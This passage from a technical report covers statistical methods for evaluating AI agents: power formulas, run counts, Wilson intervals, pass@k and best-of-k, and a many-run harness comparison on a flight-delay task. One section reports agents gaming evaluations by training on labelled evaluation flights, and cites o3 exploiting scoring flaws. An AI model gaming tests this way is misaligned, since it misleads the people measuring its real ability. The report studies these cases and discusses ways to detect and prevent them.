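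The effect was much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software repositories. The correlation within a repository was only about 0.04, and it arose partly because some repositories have harder tasks than others. Even so, 40 tasks from two randomly chosen repositories gave a score only as precise as one from about 26 tasks chosen at random from the whole benchmark.

An evaluator who tests on few sources cannot correct for this afterwards from those results alone. Qiu tried a common correction, which resamples whole repositories to calculate a 95% interval. With two repositories, the interval contained the true score only 53% of the time, and with one repository it never did. Two repositories provide very little information about how much repositories differ, so that information has to come from elsewhere, and earlier public results can supply it. Qiu used ten past submissions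 to SWE-bench Verified to predict the increase in spread for a typical new submission, and the prediction was accurate to within 3% as long as the tasks came from at least two repositories.

### The power formula

Before starting an experiment, researchers can calculate how many tasks they need. Miller's formula for a paired comparison is:

N = (z₁ + z₂)² × (D + W₁ / K₁ + W₂ / K₂) / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference the researchers want to detect. z₁ depends on the significance level (the chance of reporting a difference when none exists) and is 1.96 for the usual 5%. z₂ depends on the power (the chance of detecting a difference of size δ if it exists) and is 0.84 for the usual 80%, so (z₁ + z₂)² is about 7.85. Because δ is squared, halving it quadruples the number of tasks needed.

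Miller's main example contains a mistake. It assumes two models whose scores each have a variance of 1/12 across questions, with a correlation of 0.5 and no run-to-run noise. Miller sets D, the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on each question, at 1/9 and concludes that detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions. But D should be 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24, which is 1/12, and the formula gives 727 questions.

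For a fixed number of tasks, the same formula gives the smallest difference that the benchmark can reliably detect. Miller calculates that with 198 questions and a W of 1/6 for each model, this minimum falls from 13.2 to 7.5 points when each model answers every question ten times instead of once. With the corrected D, it falls from 12.9 to 6.8 points. Miller's reduction comes from assumed variances, although *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes it as a measured result. Repeated answers still help, but how much depends on the benchmark.

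The guide recommends setting δ at the smallest improvement that would change a decision and writing it down before seeing any results. Calculating power afterwards from the observed gap does not replace this step, because a small gap will always make the comparison appear to have had low power.

### Runs needed on a fixed benchmark

For a question about a fixed set of tasks, the calculation is simpler. Bjarnason and colleagues use the standard deviation of a complete benchmark run, σ:

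runs per arm = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × σ² / δ²

They apply it to the smallest, median and largest standard deviations from their 60,000 coding runs. With 80% power and a 5% significance level, each agent needs this many benchmark runs:

| Difference to detect | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
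| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Stricter standards require more runs. At the median spread, detecting a two-point gain takes 14 runs per agent at a 1% significance level, or 15 runs at the 5% level with 95% power.

A comparison with too few runs can miss a real difference, and any significant difference it does find can be misleading. Suppose a new agent is truly one point better than an existing one, the standard deviation across runs is 1.5 points, and each agent runs once. The gap between their scores is significant only if it exceeds 4.2 points in either direction, which happens about 8% of the time. Every significant result therefore overstates the size of the difference at least fourfold, and about one in ten has the wrong agent ahead.

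The table assumes that both agents' scores have the same spread, that the tasks stay fixed, and that the scores follow a normal distribution. Bjarnason and colleagues tested for normality and found no significant departure from it in 11 of their 12 configurations, although a test on ten runs could easily miss one.

The formula also assumes that researchers already know the spread. If they have to estimate it from the same runs, a comparison that required nine runs requires about ten. The difference matters more at the bottom of the table, where the formula gives two runs per agent as enough to detect a five-point gain 80% of the time. With an estimated spread, two runs detect it less than half the time. Researchers can't estimate the spread from a single run.

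The total scores from a few runs give a poor estimate of how much scores vary between runs. If three benchmark runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to more than 9. Wang recommends measuring the variance on each task separately and then combining the results. In a simulation with 100 tasks and five runs, this made the variance of the estimate about 500 times smaller. The method assumes that tasks vary independently within a run, so it misses any noise that the tasks share.

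### Working PaperBench through

Claude's score on a single paper has a run-to-run standard deviation of 6.6 points, so its average over one pass through PaperBench's 20 papers has a standard deviation of 6.6 / √20, or about 1.5 points. According to the table above, detecting a two-point gain on these papers takes about nine passes per agent. At o1's price of about $9,300 a pass, that would cost about $84,000 for one agent and $168,000 for two.

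The general question is harder to answer. The next table applies the paired formula to Claude and o1 and assumes that any new papers would vary as much as the existing 20. It gives the smallest difference that each design could detect with 80% power:

| Papers | Runs per paper for each agent | On these papers | On papers like these |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 6.2 points | 7.5 points |
| 20 | 3 | 3.6 | 5.5 |
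| 20 | 9 | 2.1 | 4.7 |
| 20 | Unlimited | 0 | 4.2 |
| 60 | 1 | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| 150 | 3 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

Three runs per paper were enough for Starace and colleagues' comparison. Claude's 6.6-point lead in BasicAgent is larger than the 5.5 points their design could reliably detect. The 95% interval for that lead, for papers of this kind, is about 2.5 to 10.7 points. The same design would usually miss a lead of two or three points, and no number of extra runs on 20 papers would reliably detect one.

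Detecting a two-point difference on papers in general would take about 150 papers with three runs each. This estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range of about 90 to 320 papers, because it depends on a variance measured on only 20 papers.

Running each paper once would lower model fees, since each agent would need about 280 runs instead of 450. But the benchmark would need about 280 papers and would cost more to build, because Starace and colleagues report that each rubric needed several full days of expert work and took weeks to complete. Once a benchmark exists, a team that cannot afford to run everything should usually attempt every paper once before repeating any, though some repeats are still necessary to measure the noise.

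### A lead that disappeared

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, published by Stephanie Jarmak in August 2026, describes a lead from single runs that shrank when the runs were repeated. Jarmak had built a tool that turns a software project's past changes into tasks for coding agents. With one run on each of five tasks, one configuration led another by 0.054. The whole lead came from a single task, on which the leading configuration scored 0.300 higher.

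Jarmak then ran both configurations three more times. The lead fell to 0.0035, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0005 to 0.0074. On the task that had produced the original lead, both configurations scored 0.800 every time. That lead had come from one unusually low baseline score.

The new interval may be too narrow, because the low score happened once and could happen again. If the baseline fails like that in one run out of five, three repeats would include no such failure about half the time. The repeats show that the original result was weak evidence of an improvement, but they don't establish that the two configurations are equally reliable.

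The example also shows why small samples need wider margins. With only five tasks, the estimate of the standard error is unreliable, so the threshold rises from the usual 1.96 standard errors to 2.78. The average difference was 2.41 standard errors, which is below that threshold.

### Error bars on small benchmarks

The usual error bar of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the mean relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results approximately follow a normal distribution. Agent benchmarks often have too few tasks for this approximation to work well. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions and checked how often the intervals contained the true score. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also did poorly.

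The usual formula for standard error is misleading when an agent passes or fails every task. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks in CORE-Bench v1.1 with the CORE-Agent harness, so the formula gives its score a standard error of zero, as if the agent could never fail a similar task.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval for simple pass-or-fail results:

[p + z² / 2N ± z × √(p(1 − p) / N + z² / 4N²)] / (1 + z² / N)

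Here p is the observed score and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 39 successes out of 39, the interval runs from 91% to 100%. The formula is also useful for safety tests in which a model fails every task. If a model fails 20 out of 20, its true success rate on similar tasks could still be as high as 16%.

Bowyer and colleagues found that when questions come in groups, clustered standard errors are also too small on small benchmarks. They had more success with a Bayesian model in which each group has its own success rate, scattered around an overall average. The test partly favored this model, because the simulated data came from the same kind of model. When they changed the data so that the model's starting assumptions were wrong, it still generally did at least as well as the usual formula.

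They acknowledge that the usual formula is fine when there is enough data, but argue that nobody can say in advance how much is enough and that the better methods take almost no compute. For PaperBench's fractional scores, a simple improvement is to replace 1.96 with 2.09, the equivalent threshold for 20 papers.

### Hierarchical models and official guidance

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends explicit statistical models, in particular generalized linear mixed models. These models can estimate how much each source contributes to the variation in scores and how difficult each question is. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST is concerned that evaluators often rely on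 unstated assumptions, confuse different measures of performance or fail to quantify uncertainty.

A simple model of this type for repeated agent runs is:

log[p / (1 − p)] = a + t + c

Here p is the agent's chance of passing a given task, a is the agent's general ability, t is how easy the task is, and c is the agent's particular strength or weakness on that task. The model treats t and c as random draws and estimates how widely each varies. If a benchmark has several tasks per paper, the model can include another term for the paper. Such models are called hierarchical because runs belong to tasks and tasks belong to papers.

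One fitted model can be used for a comparison on the benchmark's tasks or on tasks in general. The interval for the benchmark's tasks is based on the estimated values of t and c. The interval for tasks in general is wider because it is based on newly drawn values.

A hierarchical model also moves extreme results towards the average, because they are probably partly luck. On its best PaperBench paper, Claude averaged about 41% over three runs, compared with about 20% overall. Given the variation between runs and between papers, a better estimate of its true score on that paper is about 37%. With only one run, the adjustment would be larger.

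With 20 papers, any method, including these models, will estimate the variation between papers imprecisely, and the result will depend partly on the model's assumptions.

NIST has also drafted broader guidance, NIST AI 800-2, which covers both language models and agents. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents the draft, which was open for comment until 31 March 2026. The practices are voluntary, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which submits the university's findings on agent reliability.

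### When repeated runs cost too much

The main objection to repeated runs is that their cost could put careful evaluation out of reach for universities and small companies. Bjarnason and colleagues, who work at a university, accept this concern but argue that decisions based on noise cost more in the long run. The cost of repeated runs also varies widely. Their 40,000 runs of two 32-billion-parameter models used about 3,500 hours of processor time, so nine benchmark runs of one agent on all 500 tasks would take about 400 hours. Nine PaperBench passes at o1's prices would be much more expensive.

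Large effects take few runs to detect. With a known spread of 1.5 points, one run of each agent is enough to detect a gap of about six points on a fixed benchmark. On PaperBench, o1 scored 11 points higher after the change of harness, and one run in each harness would almost certainly have revealed that gap. So a team can begin with a few runs and continue only if the gap is small. It should plan the stopping points in advance, because testing for significance after each of five batches raises the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 14%.

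Teams can also give more runs to tasks whose results vary. Suppose an agent has an even chance of success on 20 of 100 tasks and always gets the same result on the other 80. Running every task five times takes 500 runs and gives a standard error of 1.0 point for the score on these 100 tasks. Running the stable tasks once and the others 21 times uses the same 500 runs but reduces the standard error to 0.5 points. The benchmark score must still give every task equal weight, or the tasks with more runs will dominate it.

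Nobody knows beforehand which tasks are stable. An agent that fails a task one time in ten will pass three trial runs 73% of the time. If the team then stops and records a perfect score for that task, the estimate will be too high. A safer method is to use trial runs or earlier agents' results to decide how many runs each task gets, then calculate the score from new runs.

Giving some agents more runs than others usually saves less. If a new agent costs four times as much to run as the baseline and is equally noisy, the best plan is to run the baseline twice as often, but this reduces the variance of the estimated difference by only 10% for the same money. A baseline shared across several comparisons also needs extra runs, because chance error in its score affects all of them. When a team compares four new agents with one baseline, the baseline should have about twice as many runs as each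 new agent.

Cheaper grading saves much only when grading is a large part of the total cost. In a preliminary test on one submission, Starace and colleagues cut grading costs about tenfold by having the judge grade whole branches of a rubric at once. That would lower the cost of an o1 pass only from about $9,300 to $8,100, because most of the money is spent on running the agent.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests three runs per configuration as a workable minimum. Three runs will reveal some outliers, but on PaperBench they cannot reliably detect a difference smaller than about 3.6 points, even when both configurations are tested on the same 20 papers. A team limited to three runs can still publish every run's result and state the smallest difference its experiment could have detected. Other researchers can then add runs under the same conditions.

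## Choosing the best run and ranking agents

A team that has run an agent several times on each task can publish the agent's average result, its best result, or the share of tasks it solved every time. These numbers can differ widely, and each measures something different.

### Pass@k, pass^k and best-of-k

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed, each averaged over the tasks. If an agent has attempted a task m times and succeeded c times, Bjarnason and colleagues estimate them as:

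pass@k = average over tasks of [1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)]

pass^k = average over tasks of [C(c, k) / C(m, k)]

Suppose an agent succeeds in 4 of 10 attempts at a task. Those ten attempts form 120 groups of three, of which 20 contain only failures and 4 contain only successes. Pass@3, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds, is therefore estimated at 100/120, or 83%, and pass^3, the chance that all three succeed, at 4/120, or 3%. Treating the agent's true success rate as exactly 40% gives 78% and 6% instead. On average, this method underestimates pass@k and overestimates pass^k.

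In the 60,000-run coding study, DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym harness solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt (pass@1). It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and 15.5% in all five (pass^5), so about 37% of tasks had mixed results. Devstral-2 in nano-agent was more consistent, with mixed results on about 27% of tasks. Its pass@1 was 63.5%, its pass@5 was 76.2% and its pass^5 was 49.1%.

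If DeepSWE-preview had a 34.4% chance of solving each task, its pass@5 would be 88% and its pass^5 would be 0.5%. The real figures are much closer together because its chance of success varies widely between tasks.

Two agents' pass@k scores are comparable only if k, the number of attempts, is the same. In R2E-Gym, Devstral-2 averaged 34.9% on one attempt, about the same as DeepSWE-preview. Comparing that score with DeepSWE-preview's pass@5 would give DeepSWE-preview an apparent 18-point lead, entirely because of the extra attempts.

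Best-of-k extends pass@k to tasks with partial credit by keeping the highest of k scores. With n scores sorted from the lowest, s₁, to the highest, sₙ, its expected value is:

expected best of k = Σ sᵣ × C(r − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k)

The expected best score of k runs can be estimated as a weighted average of all the scores, where each score's weight is the probability that it is the highest in a random group of k. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's three PaperBench scores on the LBCS paper were 10.3%, 12.8% and 36.4%. Their average is 19.8%, the expected best of two is 28.5%, and the best of three is 36.4%. The best-of-three figure is the score of one unusually good run, so a reliable estimate needs many more runs than k.

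### How much selection adds to a score

If scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of ten is 1.54 above it. With a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between benchmark runs, a team that publishes the best of three runs adds about 1.3 points to its score, and one that publishes the best of ten adds about 2.3.

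Choosing the best attempt separately for each task raises the score much more. Claude's standard deviation on a single PaperBench paper is 6.6 points, so keeping its best of three runs on every paper would add about 5.6 points. Averaging over 20 papers doesn't reduce this gain, because selection raises every paper's score. PaperBench's human baseline was also a best of three and benefited in the same way.

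### Selection in ResearchClawBench

The highest score in a table is partly a result of selection too, even when each agent was run only once. *ResearchClawBench* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 40 tasks from ten fields of science, each based on a published paper that the agent does not see. The agent receives a research question, related papers and data, and writes a report. GPT-5.1 grades the report against a rubric that experts wrote from the hidden paper, with 50 points for matching the paper and up to 100 for going beyond it.

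In the main results, each agent ran once per task. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 had the highest average score, 21.5, followed by EvoScientist with GPT-5.4 at 18.8. Its average lead per task was 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.7, which is weak evidence that Claude Code would also lead on similar tasks.

Xu and colleagues also take the best score on each task from eight agent configurations, which gives an average of 25.8. Single runs are not enough to tell how much of the gain over Claude Code's 21.5 is luck, and the same is true of the CORE-Bench scores that take the best of three harnesses.

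The only result in the study above 50 points was EvoScientist's 55.6 on a physics task about electrons in graphene. Xu and colleagues treat scores above 50 as a sign of potential for new discoveries and caution that each would need further checking. EvoScientist's score is the highest of more than 900, so it is probably higher than the agent would average on that task.

Leaving out failed runs is another form of selection. Xu and colleagues tested 17 language models in one shared harness, and their averages omit runs that crashed. Counting the crashes as zeros changes the order at the top:

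| Model | Crashed runs | Published average | Average with crashes as zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 of 40 | 20.7 | 18.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 19.9 | 18.4 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 6 | 18.7 | 15.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0 | 18.2 | 18.2 |

Counting crashed runs as zeros is fairer than excluding them only if the models caused the crashes. A benchmark report can therefore give both averages, as the GAIA experiment did for its software fault.

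### When keeping the best run is fair

Best-of-k is the right measure when users can run the agent several times, check the results and keep one, as a programmer with a good set of tests can. The score should then come with the cost of all k attempts, and the baseline should get the same number of attempts or the same budget.

Pass^k is more relevant when nobody will check the result. It comes from τ-bench, where an agent that changes a customer's booking does not get a second attempt.

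Many users can check results only imperfectly. If scores are roughly normal, and the user's way of judging attempts has a correlation of ρ with their true quality, then:

expected gain from best-of-k = ρ × (expected maximum of k draws, in standard deviations) × σ

Choosing the best of three attempts with a perfect check gives a result 0.85 standard deviations better than an average attempt, where the standard deviation is that of true quality between attempts. If the check's scores correlate with true quality at 0.5, the gain is about 0.42. Someone replicating a paper whose results are uncertain may have no good check, and would then gain little from choosing among five replications.

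### One task, 52 runs per pairing

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) tested both uses of repeated runs, choosing a result and ranking agents, on one machine-learning task. The agent has to improve working code that trains a model to predict whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. The model uses eight facts about the flight, such as the airline, route and departure time.

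The agent has 100,000 flights from 2005 for training and 100,000 from 2006 for evaluating its changes. It can run up to 40 experiments of two minutes each. The researchers then score the final code on another million flights from 2006 that the agent never sees. The score is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a randomly chosen punctual one, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

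The unchanged starting code serves as the control and scores an AUC of 0.7148. Retraining the same program changes the AUC by only about 0.0002, and the limited size of the hidden test adds an error of roughly 0.0005. Differences of 0.01 or more between runs therefore come almost entirely from what the agents did.

In a first round, the researchers tried six harnesses with six models, three times each. On four of the six models, the gap between the best and worst harness was about the same size as the gap between one harness's best and worst runs. They then took three harnesses (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) and ran each 52 times with two open-weight models, under fixed settings. The results, leaving out ten runs that broke the task's rules, were:

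| Harness and model | Mean AUC | Standard deviation between runs | Median best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| pi, GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.7361 | 0.0104 | 0.7460 |
| Hermes, GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.7379 | 0.0112 | 0.7461 |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.7400 | 0.0097 | 0.7486 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.7403 | 0.0096 | 0.7488 |
| Hermes, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.7441 | 0.0109 | 0.7535 |
| pi, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.7456 | 0.0125 | 0.7567 |

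The median standard deviation across runs of the same pairing was 0.0107, about three times the standard deviation of the six pairings' means, 0.0036. It was also larger than the gap between the best and worst means, 0.0095.

Scores varied partly with how much computing each run did. Within pairings, the rank correlation between processor time and score was 0.55. The runs that used less than a quarter of their allowance still ran all 40 experiments, but they chose methods that needed less computing. Forcing an agent to compute more might not raise its score, because the correlation may arise from agents continuing for longer when their search is already going well.

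### How many runs a ranking takes

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculated how often a team would pick the weaker of two harnesses if it compared them on the same model using three runs of each. The weaker harness came out ahead in 28% to 44% of possible draws, depending on the pair, with the highest rates for the closest pairs.

They also ran the three harnesses 52 times each with GLM-5.3, a larger model from the same family as GLM-5.3 Flash. This let them compare differences of several sizes, with the number of runs needed for 80% power:

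| Comparison | Difference in AUC | In run-to-run standard deviations | Runs per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved code and starting code | 0.0277 | 2.7 | Not calculated |
| GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.0091 | 0.9 | 21 |
| Best and worst harness on GLM-5.3 | 0.0067 | 0.6 | 39 |
| Best and worst harness on GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.0039 | 0.4 | 113 |

Very few runs are enough to clearly show the improvement over the starting code. In the main experiment, every run that followed the rules beat that code, although the weakest did so by only 0.0007. The researchers did not test whether an ordinary automatic search over the model's settings would have done as well.

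The larger model's advantage is also well established, at 7.1 times its standard error, so the experiment could detect a moderate difference. But if a team ran each model only once, the smaller model would have a 28% chance of winning.

The figures for ranking harnesses are much less certain. The 0.0039 gap on GLM-5.3 Flash has a 95% interval from about zero to 0.0078. About 29 runs per harness would be enough to detect a gap at the top of that range, but no number would be enough at the bottom. The researchers also picked the widest gaps after seeing the results, which tends to exaggerate them. Even 52 runs of each harness are only enough to reliably detect a gap of about 0.006 or more, so this unusually large experiment could not fully rank three harnesses on one task.

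The ranking also depended on the model. OpenCode had the highest mean with GLM-5.3 Flash, while pi had the highest with the other two models. Moving to the larger GLM model improved pi's score by 0.0152, compared with 0.0067 for Hermes and 0.0055 for OpenCode. Chance alone would rarely produce such uneven gains (p = 0.002), but the researchers noticed the pattern only after the runs. Both comparisons that show the pattern also use the same GLM-5.3 Flash runs as their baseline, and pi did worst in those runs. If pi's scores there were low by chance, its gains with both other models would look too large.

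### Rule-breaking among the highest scores

The task rules forbid training on the labelled evaluation flights. They also forbid calculating features from the batch of flights being scored, because each prediction would then depend on which other flights were in the batch. Of the 312 runs in the main experiment, five broke the first rule and five others broke the second. These ten runs included the seven highest scores. Removing all ten runs lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695.

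Only 3% of the 312 runs broke a rule, but a team that drew ten runs at random and kept the one with the highest score would pick a rule-breaking run at least 20% of the time. The averages are much less affected. Including the ten rule-breaking runs changes the gap between the best and worst pairing from 0.0095 to 0.0098.

No run had access to the hidden flights, so the high scores are not simply measurement errors. An agent that trains on the evaluation flights gets more data from the same year as the test, and its model may really be better. Comparing it with agents that used only the data they were allowed is still unfair.

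The same problem has occurred in other evaluations. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite METR's test of OpenAI's o3, in which the model exploited flaws in the scoring in 7 of 164 attempts at one set of tasks. Counting those attempts as successes would have put o3 well above human experts. They also cite a study of 34 tasks in which, in 403 runs, agents raised a public score by copying its labels or training on them. Explicitly instructing the agents not to use the labels mostly stopped this.

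Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran two automatic checks for violations on every final program and published a verdict, with reasons, for each program they flagged. The checks could still have missed violations they weren't designed to find. It is safer to prevent violations, for example by keeping the labels on a separate server that returns only a score. An evaluator can also test whether a prediction depends on the other flights in its batch by changing those flights and seeing whether the prediction changes.

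### Three runs can improve the result

A few runs are too few to rank the harnesses, but they are enough to get a better program. The researchers calculated the effect of making k attempts, rejecting any that broke the rules, and keeping the one with the best score on the evaluation flights. The table gives the kept program's AUC on the hidden flights:

| Attempts | Median | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
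|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7412 | 0.7220 | 0.7587 |
| 3 | 0.7493 | 0.7355 | 0.7641 |
| 5 | 0.7526 | 0.7409 | 0.7645 |
| 10 | 0.7548 | 0.7460 | 0.7663 |

Three attempts improved the median by 0.0081, with a 95% interval from 0.0063 to 0.0098. Going from three attempts to ten added only another 0.0055. The low end rose much more than the high end, so the extra attempts mainly protect against a bad run.

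Choosing the best run is easier than ranking agents because it compares finished programs, and the evaluation flights measure each program's quality very precisely. Within a pairing, the evaluation and hidden scores had a rank correlation of 0.99. To rank two harnesses, a team has to estimate the average quality of the programs each might produce, and each run provides only one example.

Repeated attempts can also substitute for a better model. The median best-of-three result with GLM-5.3 Flash was 0.7473, almost equal to the median of 0.7482 for a single attempt with GLM-5.3. At the list prices the researchers used, three attempts with the smaller model cost about $1.90, and one attempt with the larger model cost about $9.50. These figures exclude any discount for reusing earlier input and the work of checking for violations. When both models had the same number of attempts, the larger one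 still did better.

The researchers devised this way of choosing after they had scored the runs, so it still needs a test on new ones.

### Results on a later year's flights

The evaluation flights and the hidden flights both came from 2006. To see whether the improvements would last, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka retrained the programs and scored them on a million flights from 2007. The average gain over the starting code fell by two thirds, from 0.0280 to 0.0092. Of the 446 rule-following programs, 33 did worse than the starting code on the 2007 flights, whereas none had on the 2006 flights.

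The differences between configurations shrank as well. The larger model's advantage fell from 0.0091 to 0.0027, and detecting it would take about 82 runs per arm instead of 21. The difference in gains between harnesses was no longer distinguishable from chance. The rule-breaking runs still ranked at the top.

Choosing the best of three attempts still helped, but the benefit fell from 0.0081 to 0.0022. The formula for an imperfect check predicts about this drop. Scores on the two years had a rank correlation of only 0.38 within pairings, and the standard deviation between runs was 0.0060 on the 2007 flights, so the expected gain is 0.38 × 0.85 × 0.0060, or about 0.002. A program's score on last year's data is therefore a weak guide to its performance next year.

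The researchers did not test why the gains shrank. The agents may have tuned their code to patterns specific to 2006, although the starting code did slightly better on the 2007 flights.

### What one task can establish

Repeating one task many times measures run-to-run variance very well but doesn't measure variance between tasks. A harness that leads on flight delays could trail on medical records or image recognition. The task also involves improving existing code, so results could vary more or vary less for agents that must work from a paper's description.

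These run counts are for a single task. If a fixed benchmark had 20 equally noisy tasks and the gap between harnesses were the same on each, the 113 runs per harness could be split across the tasks, or about six runs per task. In practice, the gap probably varies between tasks.

Another limitation is that the models ran on hosted services that could have changed during testing, and the larger GLM model ran a day later than the smaller one. But scores did not drift within the later set of runs, and the first round, which tested both models on the same day, found a similar advantage of 0.0075. The departure times in the data are also actual times, which a real forecast would not have, although the instructions called them scheduled times. All the agents had the same data, so this does not bias the comparison between them, but an AUC of 0.74 overstates how well anyone could predict delays in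 advance.
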